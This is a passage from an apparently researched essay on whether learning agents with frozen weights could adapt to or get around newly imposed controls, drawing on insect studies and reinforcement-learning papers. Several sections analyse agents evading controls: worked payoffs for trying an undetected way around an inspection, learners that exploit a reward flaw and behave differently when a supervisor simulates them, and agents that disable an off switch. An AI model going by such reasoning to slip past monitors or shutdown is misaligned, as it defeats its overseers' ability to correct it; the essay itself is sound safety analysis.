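The deaths in the tubes cannot explain the difference either. Sougoufara and colleagues put mortality at 30 to 40 per cent. Even if 40 per cent of the *Aedes* females had died, and all of them would otherwise have fed through the treated net, about 30 per cent of the survivors would still have fed, which is twice the observed share.

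In another test, the mosquitoes chose between two resting compartments. One contained a tube of insecticide-treated paper behind mesh, so they could smell it but not touch it. Females that had not been exposed before split about equally between the compartments. After one exposure, 76 per cent of *Aedes* and 83 per cent of *Culex* rested in the compartment without insecticide.

The experiments leave open exactly what the mosquitoes learned. The researchers tested each group only with the insecticide it had already been exposed to. The results could look the same if poisoning made mosquitoes more sensitive to strong chemical smells in general. A test with a different, harmless smell would help to rule this out or confirm it.

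The nets also remained useful after the mosquitoes learned to avoid them. Most of the exposed females still died when they faced a treated net, and they bit the rat far less often than the others did. Learned avoidance therefore meant that the net killed a smaller share of the mosquitoes but prevented more bites, at least in a tunnel with only one host, whereas in a village the same mosquitoes might find someone without a net.

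Mosquitoes can learn only from insecticide exposures they survive, which are common in practice. *Sublethal insecticide exposure of larvae affects the blood-feeding behaviour of adult mosquitoes* explains that a treated net can irritate a mosquito so much that it flies off before receiving a lethal dose. Sougoufara and colleagues add that sublethal exposure is more likely when nets are old or damaged, or when mosquitoes are already resistant. Resistance can therefore give individual mosquitoes more opportunities to learn.

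### Selecting flies for learning

The ability to learn is a product of natural selection, and researchers can observe this in fruit flies, which have a new generation every two weeks. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept eight populations under conditions that favoured learning and eight as controls. Mery's doctoral thesis reprints the study and adds more experiments.

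In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then offered fresh jelly without quinine for another six hours. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours, on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more offspring. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. The control flies never encountered quinine.

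When the right fruit alternates each generation, a fixed preference doesn't help for long. Suppose a fly and its descendants always lay 80 per cent of their eggs on orange. They place 80 per cent on the right fruit in one generation and 20 per cent in the next, so their score over two generations is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Flies with no preference score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Flies that learn well enough to place 60 per cent correctly every time score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

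From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. Selected flies with no experience of quinine had the same preference between orange and pineapple as the control flies, so their innate taste had not changed. The selected flies also learned better than the controls with apple and tomato, which had not been used in the selection.

The selected flies also learned faster and remembered longer. A single 45-minute session with quinine changed their preference, while control flies needed three to five sessions. After five sessions, the effect was still detectable three hours later in the selected flies, but had disappeared within two hours in the controls. After seven sessions, however, the control flies had learned as much as the selected ones. Selection had strengthened an ability the flies already had, so the experiment does not show how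 learning first arises.

The improvement had drawbacks. Mery raised larvae from each population together with larvae of a standard strain. With plenty of food, both kinds of population survived equally well, but when food was short, larvae from the populations selected for learning did worse than the controls. These larvae had never had to learn anything about quinine, so the ability was a disadvantage even when they didn't use it. In another experiment, flies that repeatedly had to learn laid fewer eggs.

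Mery found that learning improved even when the right fruit was the same in every generation. Biologists usually expect learning to evolve in changing environments, because a fixed response is more efficient when the best choice stays the same. A plausible reason for Mery's result is that learning helps while the innate preference is still weak. Kawecki's *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes evidence that learning can speed up genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others. Something similar may happen in neural networks when in-context learning fades during training, as Zisman and colleagues described.

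### Which cues are worth learning

Learning helps only if experience is a good guide to what happens next. If a bitter taste in the morning didn't predict which fruit was better in the afternoon, flies would gain nothing by changing their preference.

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested this idea over 40 generations of fruit flies. They paired quinine with colours and odours and varied how reliably each cue indicated where the quinine was. Dunlap told her university's news service that some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others about colour better than odour (UMSL, 2014). The difference depended on how reliable each cue had been in earlier generations.

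This suggests an explanation for Garcia and Koelling's result. Over many generations of rats, taste was probably a better guide to poisonous food than lights or sounds, so selection favoured rats that blamed the taste. This explanation also implies that an animal may fail to learn about a danger if the warning comes from the wrong kind of cue.

### Genes and weights

Selection sets a fly's genes much as outer training sets a network's weights, and both can produce a learner. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, quinine was bad in every generation, and the flies already avoided it at the start, laying less than 2 per cent of their eggs on jelly that contained it. The fruit to avoid changed, so each fly had to learn which one it was. Outer training similarly stores what stays the same across tasks in the weights and leaves what changes to be learned from context.

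The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution and meta-learning as cases where a slow outer process trains a faster inner one. It points out that evolution plays no part once a brain is running. Similarly, outer training can no longer help a deployed network with frozen weights adapt to a new control.

Further outer training with the control in place is therefore the counterpart of pests evolving resistance. If ways around the control earn more reward, the updates make the network more likely to use them, even if it has no memory. Selection among finished models could have the same effect. Suppose developers test twenty versions of a model under a new check and release the one that completes the most tasks. They may have chosen a version whose violations the check happens to miss, even though no version learned anything during the test.

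Like the effects of a slow-acting bait, a penalty can come too late for an inner learner to trace it to its cause, because the relevant action has already dropped out of the learner's context. Further outer training may still respond to such a penalty. ORBIT, for example, gives every action in a trial the same credit or blame, so it can make a harmful action less likely without identifying it, provided the penalty arrives before the trial ends.

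Genes and weights differ in how much they can store, which weakens the comparison. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genes cannot specify each connection separately. A large network's weights can hold many ready-made solutions, so outer training is under less pressure to produce a learner than evolution was, unless the tasks are numerous and varied.

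### Byrnes's objection to the evolution analogy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects a stronger version of the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. The analogy he criticises includes three claims about how people will build AGI: an outer algorithm will search for an inner one, the outer algorithm will do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm will be the AGI without further help from the outer one. Byrnes thinks any two of these could be true, but not all three.

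He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write. A person's learning during life then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained network. Evolution has no counterpart in the program, because engineers produce the code as evolution produced the genome.

Byrnes points out that engineers studied wings and aerodynamics to build flying machines, instead of breeding machines over many generations, and that people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He also argues that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but follow fairly simple principles, so he expects people to go on designing them.

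Meta-learning is an obvious objection. He replies that, as far as he knows, meta-learning research only adjusts some settings of human-designed learning algorithms, and that any exceptions have not produced the best results in the field.

His description does not fit RL². Duan and colleagues let outer training determine how the network explored, and other researchers later had to examine such networks to find out what they were computing.

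Byrnes's point about results is harder to dismiss. RL² fell behind a standard algorithm on long bandit problems, and AdA learned quickly only within one simulated world. Language models, the most important case, now do far more with frozen weights than GPT-3 could, which counts in favour of the view he opposes. But the evidence that they learn well from reward in their context is mixed. His prediction also concerns the likeliest route to AGI, so it could be right even though inner learners exist.

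His version of the analogy does expose a problem with using animals as evidence about frozen weights. A mosquito that avoids an insecticide a day after exposure has probably stored the memory by changing connections between its neurons, which correspond more closely to a network's weights than to its activations. In this respect, the avoidance resembles the slow learning of Hattori and colleagues' mice more than their quick adjustment from one choice to the next. The mosquito experiments show that an animal can adapt after one bad experience, but not that a network could do the same with its weights frozen.

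Byrnes expects that an AGI would probably continue updating itself while in use, as the brain does. Such a system could adapt to a control while working and keep the change even after the experience is no longer in its context.

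## What an inner learner would need in order to adapt to a new control

A network with frozen weights has to learn about a new control from its context, and what it can learn there depends on what the control changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey from July 2026, lists eight parts of a decision problem that can change while an agent acts. Four of them cover most controls: rewards, the effects of actions, the available actions and observations. The survey groups constraints with rewards, but the table lists constraints separately because an agent may receive a separate number for breaking a limit.

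| What the control changes | Example on a grid | What becomes of the agent's earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A square that paid 1 now pays 0 | The best earlier episodes show a route that no longer pays |
| Effects of actions | A door now leads back to the start | The record predicts the wrong outcome |
| Available actions | The agent can no longer move left | Some recorded moves are impossible |
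| Observations | The agent no longer sees its coordinates | The record no longer matches what the agent sees |
| An explicit constraint | Some squares now add 1 to a cost, with a limit of 3 per episode | The record contains no costs, so it doesn't show which squares to avoid |

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to control an agent's actions. Suppose the speed limit is 5. If the agent chooses 8, action replacement substitutes some permitted speed, such as a full stop, while action projection substitutes the nearest permitted speed, which is 5. Action masking offers the agent only speeds up to 5, so it cannot choose 8.

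All three are hard limits. If the model used to check the agent's actions covers everything relevant to safety, the agent cannot go faster than 5, whatever it learns. Under a soft constraint, which works through the reward or a cost, the agent can still drive at 8 and incur the penalty. An inner learner under a sound hard limit can therefore adapt only by finding the best permitted action.

### Timing and visibility

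The survey also classifies changes by how they unfold and how visible they are. An unannounced change in reward is "reward/abrupt/partial", where "partial" means the agent can discover the change after several interactions. A speed limit that falls slightly every week is a gradual change, and inspections that come and go are a recurring change.

An instruction announces the most visible controls. The least visible ones show up only as a drop in reward that could have several explanations, or as evidence that arrives long after the action that caused it. Adapting to a hidden control requires an agent to explore and revise its beliefs, whereas an agent that adapts to an announced one may only have followed an instruction. An agent may also fail to adapt to an announced control, because its network may treat the announcement as irrelevant.

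### Outdated context

A new control can make the agent's own experience misleading. Suppose a route has given a reward of 1 on each of 40 attempts, and a control then cuts that reward to 0, while a permitted alternative gives 0.6. An agent that averages its whole record needs 27 failed attempts before the old route's average falls below 0.6, while one that averages only the last five attempts needs three. The first agent forgoes 16.2 in reward during those failed attempts, and the second forgoes 1.8.

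Forgetting has a cost too. If the control operates only at certain times, the old record becomes useful again whenever it lifts, and an agent that has discarded the record has to start over. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* therefore judges a piece of context by its effect on decisions instead of its age. The value of an item c in the context C is

ν(c) = E[Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c)],

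where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. A negative value means that the agent would do better without the item.

The survey proposes a test based on the same idea, in which researchers run a frozen agent twice after a change, once with only valid context and once with that context plus successful episodes from before the change. If the agent does worse in the second run, the outdated episodes are pulling it towards its old behaviour. The added episodes should have been very successful under the old rules, since the agent could too easily ignore weak ones.

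### An argument in five premises

The case for expecting an inner learner to work around a new control without further training rests on five premises:

1. The network improves at a task while its weights stay frozen.
2. A new control turns the agent's task into a different task.
3. The change leaves evidence in the agent's context before the trial ends.
4. The changed task lies within the range over which the inner learner generalises.
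5. Working around the control serves what the learner pursues better than complying does.

If only the first four are true, the learner will adapt, but it may do so by complying.

The networks trained by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues clearly satisfy the first premise. The premise is less certain for language models, because Kwon and colleagues found that improvement over repeated attempts need not come from reward. A model could therefore get better at a task and still hardly respond to a new penalty.

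### Whether a control amounts to a new task

Changes to rewards or to the effects of actions fit the formal definition of a new task directly, since both are part of the Markov decision process. Overriding an agent's actions is harder to fit. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a function to the usual model,

P(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any overriding, this is just the probability with which the policy chooses a.

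If the override depends only on what the agent would do in its present state, designers can treat it as part of the environment. For example, if a supervisor brakes whenever a car steers off the road, then steering off the road has the effect of braking. This approach fails if the override depends on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor simulates the agent in a different situation and intervenes because of what the simulated agent did there.

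In that case, an inner learner's context contains only part of the explanation. The same action in the same state may be allowed or blocked, depending on what the agent would do in a situation it has not met during the trial. The second premise therefore holds for many simple controls, but not for every kind of supervision.

### Evidence before the trial ends

An inner learner also needs some sign that the control exists. Networks trained as in RL² receive every reward as an input, but a deployed system may receive none. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that cannot always see their rewards. A second process, the monitor, either passes on the true reward or shows nothing. For example, if a human supervisor who gives the rewards leaves the room, the agent's task stays the same, but the agent can no longer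 see how well it is doing.

Unlike a POMDP, where the state is hidden, this kind of problem may hide the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out this difference and calls a problem in which rewards are never visible "hopeless". Hidden rewards also differ from rare ones, because an agent whose reward is rare still sees a 0 on every other step and can learn from it. If the agent sees a reward of 0 on a blocked route, it has evidence of a control, but if the route's reward is hidden, it has no evidence either way.

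Sometimes the agent can act to make the reward visible. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin and a large one, where the agent sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button. An agent that assumes the best about anything unknown expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the small one if it is closer. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, which earns nothing by itself. As in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the learner must give up reward to get information.

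If the agent can never see a reward, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues designed their algorithm to assume the worst in such cases. In their example, one path leads to gold and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see the result of taking the second path. After enough attempts, it settles on the gold, even if the other path leads to the treasure. An inner learner would likewise avoid an untested way around a control if its outer training had given it this habit.

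When rewards are missing, the agent may still get other evidence, such as seeing that a door is shut or reading an error message. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that language models rely heavily on such information. The third premise fails only if no rewards, observations or instructions in the context change in time.

### The range of outer training

If a control is in place from the start of a trial, the agent faces an unfamiliar task with an empty context, much as it would in the held-out tasks used to test AdA. Nothing in its context is out of date, although habits stored in its weights may still lead it to the old solution. If the control arrives partway through the trial, the agent also has to recognise that its earlier evidence no longer applies.

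For the second case, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* proposes checking whether the training data include examples in which useful context becomes invalid, and whether training then rewards the model for changing its behaviour. The check applies to each context window separately. If the rules stay the same within every window, even thousands of tasks will teach the model to identify a task but not to choose between conflicting evidence. The survey concludes that, in that case, reliable adaptation to changes is unlikely to emerge from scale alone.

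This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because many of the systems in earlier sections trained on tasks that stayed fixed throughout each trial. They might still adapt, because a general learning algorithm could extend to changing tasks, and a short memory could help by accident, as it might in Dark Room. Only tests with changed rules can show how far a particular learner generalises.

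### Three routes

The following example shows when a learner that pursues reward would look for a way around a control. The learner has n attempts left and three routes to choose from. The old route now gives a reward of 0 because of the control, and the learner already knows this. A permitted route gives 0.6. The learner has never tried the third route, which is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time.

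The permitted and untried routes have the same payoffs as the two arms in the earlier example of exploration in RL². If a failure loses only that attempt's reward, trying the untried route first earns 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1) on average over n attempts, compared with 0.6n for always taking the permitted route.

If a failure ends the trial, an agent that starts with the unknown route earns n in half the cases and nothing in the other half, or 0.5n on average. This is less than the 0.6n it would average on the permitted route, whatever the value of n. Waiting doesn't help, because switching to the unknown route after k attempts on the permitted one earns an average of 0.6k + 0.5(n − k), which is still less than 0.6n.

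| Attempts left | Permitted route only | Unknown route first, failure costs one attempt | Unknown route first, failure ends the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 50.0 |

The odds do not have to be even. If the unknown route works with probability p and a failure costs one attempt, trying it is worthwhile when

p > 3/(3 + 2n).

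With two attempts left, p has to be above 0.43. The threshold falls to 0.13 with ten attempts and 0.015 with a hundred, so long trials make even unlikely routes worth trying. But if a failure ends the trial, p has to be above 0.6 however many attempts remain.

A frozen network gets its estimate of p from outer training. If untried routes nearly always failed in the training tasks, the network may never try one, even one that would work. If they often succeeded, it may keep exploring where failure now has serious consequences.

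The timing of a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose each use of the unknown route gives the agent a reward of 1 during the trial but a penalty of 2 after the trial ends. Over ten uses, the agent sees a gain of 10 and later loses 20. It has no reason to switch to the permitted route during the trial, because nothing in its context suggests that route is better. If its memory is cleared before the next trial, it will make the same choice again.

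Rare penalties have a similar effect. Suppose the unknown route gives a reward of 1, but each use has a one-in-ten chance of being caught by an inspection that immediately takes away 5. The average reward is 0.5, so the permitted route is better. Yet in about 35 per cent of trials, the first ten uses bring no penalty. A learner that relies only on results from the current trial would then treat the route as safe. To do better, it would need to have learned in outer training that routes can carry rare penalties.

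The example doesn't specify whether the third route is a legitimate detour that nobody has tried or a violation that the control fails to catch. If both bring the same reward, a learner that pursues only reward treats them the same. The fifth premise therefore depends on whether the rewards reflect the purpose of the control, and on what the learner pursues.

### Learners that ignore being overridden

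Whether a reward-based learner tries to avoid a control that lowers its reward depends on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt show this by comparing four algorithms in settings where a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's action.

Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The formula uses the best action even if a supervisor will prevent the agent from taking it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges, with enough exploration, to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

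Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one next action instead of the maximum over all of them. In "virtual" Sarsa, this is the action the agent's policy would choose, so the algorithm also ignores overrides. In "empirical" Sarsa, it is the action actually taken, so the algorithm accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the present action. Evolution strategies vary whole policies and keep changes that raise the total reward, so they account for both present and later overrides.

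Langlois and Everitt's toy environment shows the differences. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other setting. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real setting, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

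| Learner | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

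The averages follow from the payoffs and the one-in-ten chance of ending up in the other setting. In all 100 training runs, each algorithm learned the behaviour shown. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept running into the supervisor and never adjusted. Despite their low reward, Langlois and Everitt consider these two algorithms arguably the most preferable of the four, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

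Indifference to overrides also has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores harmful changes too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one in which an agent can disable its off switch, though it should neither seek nor avoid interruption. Another environment contains whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. Using the off-switch environment and a simplified version of the whisky one, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

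*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

These algorithms changed their estimates or policies over millions of steps, so the results do not directly apply to a learner with frozen weights. They suggest, however, that such a learner's response to being overridden depends on the computation it performs in context. If overrides were part of its outer training, an objective based on total reward, as in RL², would favour a learner that takes account of them. A transformer trained to imitate Q-learning might instead be indifferent to them, as Q-learning is. If overrides never occurred in outer training, neither objective determines how the learner would respond to them.

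Whether an inner learner can adapt to an override could also depend on which action the context records. If the context records the action the agent chose, the override looks like a change in what that action does, and an inner learner may be able to handle it like any other change in the environment. If the context records the action that actually took place, every action still seems to have its usual effect, and the record may not show that anyone intervened.

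### Adapting by complying

Adaptation can also make an agent comply better. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that receive a cost as well as a reward after each action, together with a budget for the total cost of an episode. Their method, SCARED, maximises

E[Σₖ G(τₖ)] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[C(τₖ)] − δ),

where G(τₖ) is the reward in episode k, C(τₖ) its cost and δ the budget. The multiplier λ rises during training for as long as any episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. Outer training thus penalises the agent for going over the budget but not for using it up.

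One test used a version of Dark Room with obstacles that the agent cannot see, such as a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during training but mostly near the edge in the test, so the agent could not rely on the positions common in training. With its weights frozen, it earned more reward and incurred less cost as its context grew. Given a larger cost budget, it took more risks and earned more reward, and it stayed within the budget in nearly all episodes.

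A version of algorithm distillation, trained on the histories of agents that were learning to limit their costs, did less well. It improved more slowly in the grid, and on a simulated four-legged robot its costs rose while its reward fell. It also did not adjust its behaviour consistently to the budget.

Moeini and colleagues' results show that a learner that pursues reward does not necessarily adapt against a restriction. But the cost signal and the budget were present throughout outer training, and only the layout was new, so the agent had already learned that costs matter and only had to find out where they occurred during the test. A learner whose outer training never included a cost signal would have no reason to keep a new number in its input low.

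## Experiments in which the rules changed after training

In 2019 OpenAI trained a network to turn a Rubik's cube with a humanoid robot hand. The researchers then erased the network's memory, altered the physics or disabled a joint while it was working. Each change forced the network to cope with suddenly different conditions while its weights were frozen, though none gave it a new control. Later experiments changed an agent's map, its actions or its cost limit, and one gave language models feedback that rewarded dishonesty.

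### A robot hand trained on varied physics

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an LSTM with 1,024 units that was trained entirely in simulation, with PPO as the outer algorithm. Each goal was either to flip the whole cube or to rotate one face.

Training began with a single simulated environment, calibrated on the real robot. A program then varied physical properties such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube, within ranges that it adjusted during training. It repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range and recorded how well the network did there. It widened the range if the average result was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the average was below a lower one. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres. The simulated experience added up to about 13,000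 years.

OpenAI's researchers expected this variety to produce an inner learner instead of a set of memorised solutions. The network's inputs were the goal and noisy readings of the fingertip and cube positions. They included no reward or description of the physics, so whatever the network learned during a trial came from how the cube responded.

### Erased memory, altered physics and a disabled joint

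The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Without interference, the average time per flip fell from roughly 5.6 seconds on the first flip to about 4 seconds. In other runs, they made a change after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth.

| Change | What stayed the same | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory erased | Physics and position of the cube | Flips became slower, then faster again; failures stayed close to zero |
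| Physics redrawn at random | Memory and position of the cube | Flips became slower, then faster again; failures were more frequent than after erasing the memory |
| A random joint disabled | Memory and the rest of the physics | Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer |

The times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the trials with the hardest physics would have dropped out of the average, and it would have improved even if the network had learned nothing.

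Erasing the network's memory made flips slower, and nothing else had changed, so the network had been using that memory. These flips were still faster than the first flip of a trial because the cube was already in a good position. Part of the 1.6-second improvement therefore came from the cube's position rather than from learning.

The hand failed more often with an outdated memory than with none. The researchers suggest that it kept making movements suited to the old physics, but the new physics may also have been harder to handle. To separate these explanations, researchers could change the physics and erase the memory at the same moment. If the hand then failed less often than it did with its old memory, the outdated information was to blame.

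The disabled joint is the closest of the three to a restriction on an agent's actions. A hand that had a joint disabled mid-trial never quite caught up with one that had a joint disabled from the start. The researchers suggest that the network may have stored some information in its memory that it could no longer revise, or that it may have had ten fewer flips in which to adapt. Comparing the two hands after an equal number of flips with a disabled joint would help to decide between these explanations. The hand that started with a disabled joint also never matched an intact one, but that need not be a failure to learn, because even the best policy may be slower with a disabled joint.

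Training had varied the range of the joints and the strength of the actuators, and had sometimes mixed the network's actions with those of a second network with random weights, but it had not included a disabled joint. It also sampled new values for the main physical properties in each simulated environment instead of changing them partway through. The recovery therefore suggests that an inner learner can cope with some mid-trial changes even if its outer training contained nothing quite like them.

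A short memory may have helped the network adapt. On the real robot, the researchers noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for several seconds. They suspected that the network had forgotten how the cube behaves during a flip. If so, it would also quickly forget information that had become outdated.

### What the hand remembered

To find out what the LSTM's memory contained, the researchers trained a small separate network to guess, from the LSTM's activations alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its guesses were close to chance at the start of a trial and more than 80 per cent correct a few seconds later. Its guesses about the cube's mass were only 50 to 60 per cent correct. The researchers think that mass matters less when turning the faces of a cube, so keeping track of it would have brought the LSTM little extra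 reward during outer training.

If the first sign of a new control is something that never affected success in training, an inner learner may not store it, even though the information reaches its input.

The network also remembered more when its training environments were more varied. In a related task, turning a solid block, the researchers compared four versions of the network from training stages with increasingly varied physics. After 4.8 seconds, the reader network predicted the block's size correctly 68 per cent of the time for the version trained on the least varied physics and 83 per cent for the version trained on the most varied. The later versions had also trained for longer, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

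On the real robot, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket. The hand still managed several flips and rotations each time. They did not measure its performance, so it's unclear how much worse the hand became or whether it improved with practice. A robust policy could also cope with a glove without learning anything about it.

### Measuring recovery

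*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* notes that studies often leave out how long an agent takes to recover from a change. The survey proposes a measure of recovery time, which in simplified form is

T = the smallest k for which J(τ + k) ≥ α J*(τ + k),

where τ is the episode in which the rules change, J is the agent's average performance over a window of several episodes starting at the given point, J* is the average performance of the best policy under the current rules, and α is the share of that performance that counts as recovery.

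Suppose the window is five episodes long, α is 0.8, and the best policy always succeeds. After the change, the agent's results are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first window with at least four successes begins with the fourth episode, so the recovery time is 3.

The choice of J* matters when the change is a control. If the control lowers the highest possible reward from 1 to 0.6, an agent that earns 0.6 on a permitted route has fully recovered, but an evaluator who compared it with its earlier performance would record a failure to adapt. If an unnoticed way around the control still yields 1, the best policy earns 1, and an agent that complies never recovers when measured against that policy. A short recovery time therefore doesn't show whether the agent complied, and an agent with a long one may still have learned about the control.

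The survey adds that clearing the agent's record when the rules change makes a test easier, because the agent then only has to learn a new task from scratch. The test is harder when the context contains evidence from both before and after the change. A fair test also needs old rules to return sometimes, because otherwise an agent that remembers only the last few episodes would do well.

### A map that changes without notice

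Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested a language model on this difficult case in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. The model cannot see the map. It receives the number of its current tile, and a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal.

The training data came from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the episodes, so the data did not show an agent getting better, unlike the histories in algorithm distillation. They trained the model to estimate the value of each possible move from the whole record in its context. The record switched to a different map after every 20 to 40 episodes, so the model practiced on contexts in which earlier experience was no longer valid.

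When the researchers changed the map after 30 episodes of a test without telling the model, its performance dropped and then nearly recovered. Its weights were frozen, so it must have relied more on results from the new map than on those from the old one. This is direct evidence that a language model can learn to discount outdated context. But its training had included many changes of this kind, and the maps were only three to five tiles wide.

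The model also performed poorly without help exploring. At the start of each test, a program replaced all its moves with random ones, then gradually let the model choose more of them until it chose them all after 20 episodes. On unchanged new maps, its reward rose by about 900 per cent, but this overstates what it learned because the early episodes consisted mostly of random moves. The random moves do not explain the drop and recovery after episode 30, since they had ended by then.

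The need for help is a serious weakness when an agent faces a new control. An agent that rarely tries anything unfamiliar may notice that its usual route has stopped working but still not find another, permitted or not.

### Agents that keep receiving new tasks

Most of these tests last for minutes or a few dozen episodes. An agent working in a company might handle new tasks for months, and its context would have to carry lessons from one task to the next. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a method of training language models for this situation. Outer training teaches one model both to solve tasks and to update its own context with what it has learned about its environment. Other recent systems use a separate model for each job and train only one of the two, leaving the other unchanged. One system trains the model that solves the tasks, while others train the model that maintains the context.

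The method is close to RL². Unlike LaMer, it continues the sequence of tasks after the first success. This brings the training closer to how an agent would meet a new control, because the agent would have to keep working under the control after discovering it.

If the model can edit its own context, a short note such as "payments above 500 now need approval" could preserve the lesson long after the original exchange has left the context window, but an outdated note could last just as long. If the limit later rose to 1,000, the agent might keep asking for approval it no longer needed, and it would not discover its mistake unless it tried a payment above 500 without asking.

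### Unfamiliar actions

A control can also change what an agent is able to do. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) tested how algorithm distillation handles new actions in a version of Dark Room. Each action was a sequence of three steps, each of which could be up, down, left, right or staying put, giving 125 possible actions. The researchers used 50 for training and the other 75 for testing.

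The standard method has one output for each action, and the network learns what each output means during training. If output 12 meant "up, up, left" in every training task, the weights can store that meaning, and the network never has to infer it. The researchers compared this design with their own, Headless-AD, whose outputs have no fixed meanings.

| Actions available in the test | Standard algorithm distillation | Headless-AD |
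|---|---|---|
| The 50 training actions | Did well | Did well |
| The same 50 in a different order | Did worse | Still did well |
| 50 new actions | Did worse | Still did well |
| 75 new actions, or all 125 | Could not run without new training | Still did well |

Headless-AD represents each action by a random list of numbers, which changes at every training step. The input begins with the lists for all the available actions. The network then produces a list, and the agent takes the action whose list is most similar to it. Because the numbers are random, the network can learn what an action does only from the context, by seeing where each action led.

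Sinii and colleagues also tried training the standard network on actions in shuffled orders, but this did not help, at least at the scale they tried. Variety had been enough to turn large networks into general learners in the experiments on scrambled digits, but here the network needed a different architecture to learn the meaning of actions from its context.

The list of available actions was important in larger problems. Headless-AD trained on bandits with at most 20 arms. On bandits with 50 arms, it scored 1.02 with the list and 0.55 without it, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1. It also came close to Thompson sampling when the researchers swapped the good arms, as Laskin and colleagues had done.

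These results show that an inner learner can use actions it has never used before, but not how it would respond if an action disappeared or changed its effect mid-trial, because the set of actions stayed the same throughout each test. After such a change, an agent that had just learned what 50 actions do would have a context full of misleading examples, while the agents in these tests began with an empty context.

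Sinii and colleagues warn that an agent that learns by trying actions may do something harmful before it learns not to. A control that works through penalties has the same problem, because unless someone announces the rule, the agent can discover it only by breaking it.

### Keeping within a cost limit

In experiments by Moeini and colleagues, the agent SCARED adapted by complying with a cost budget. Besides the grid with hidden obstacles, they tested it on two simulated vehicles that move continuously and can detect an obstacle only by running into it. As the context grew, SCARED earned more reward and had fewer collisions. The agent trained by algorithm distillation also earned more reward, but its costs did not fall.

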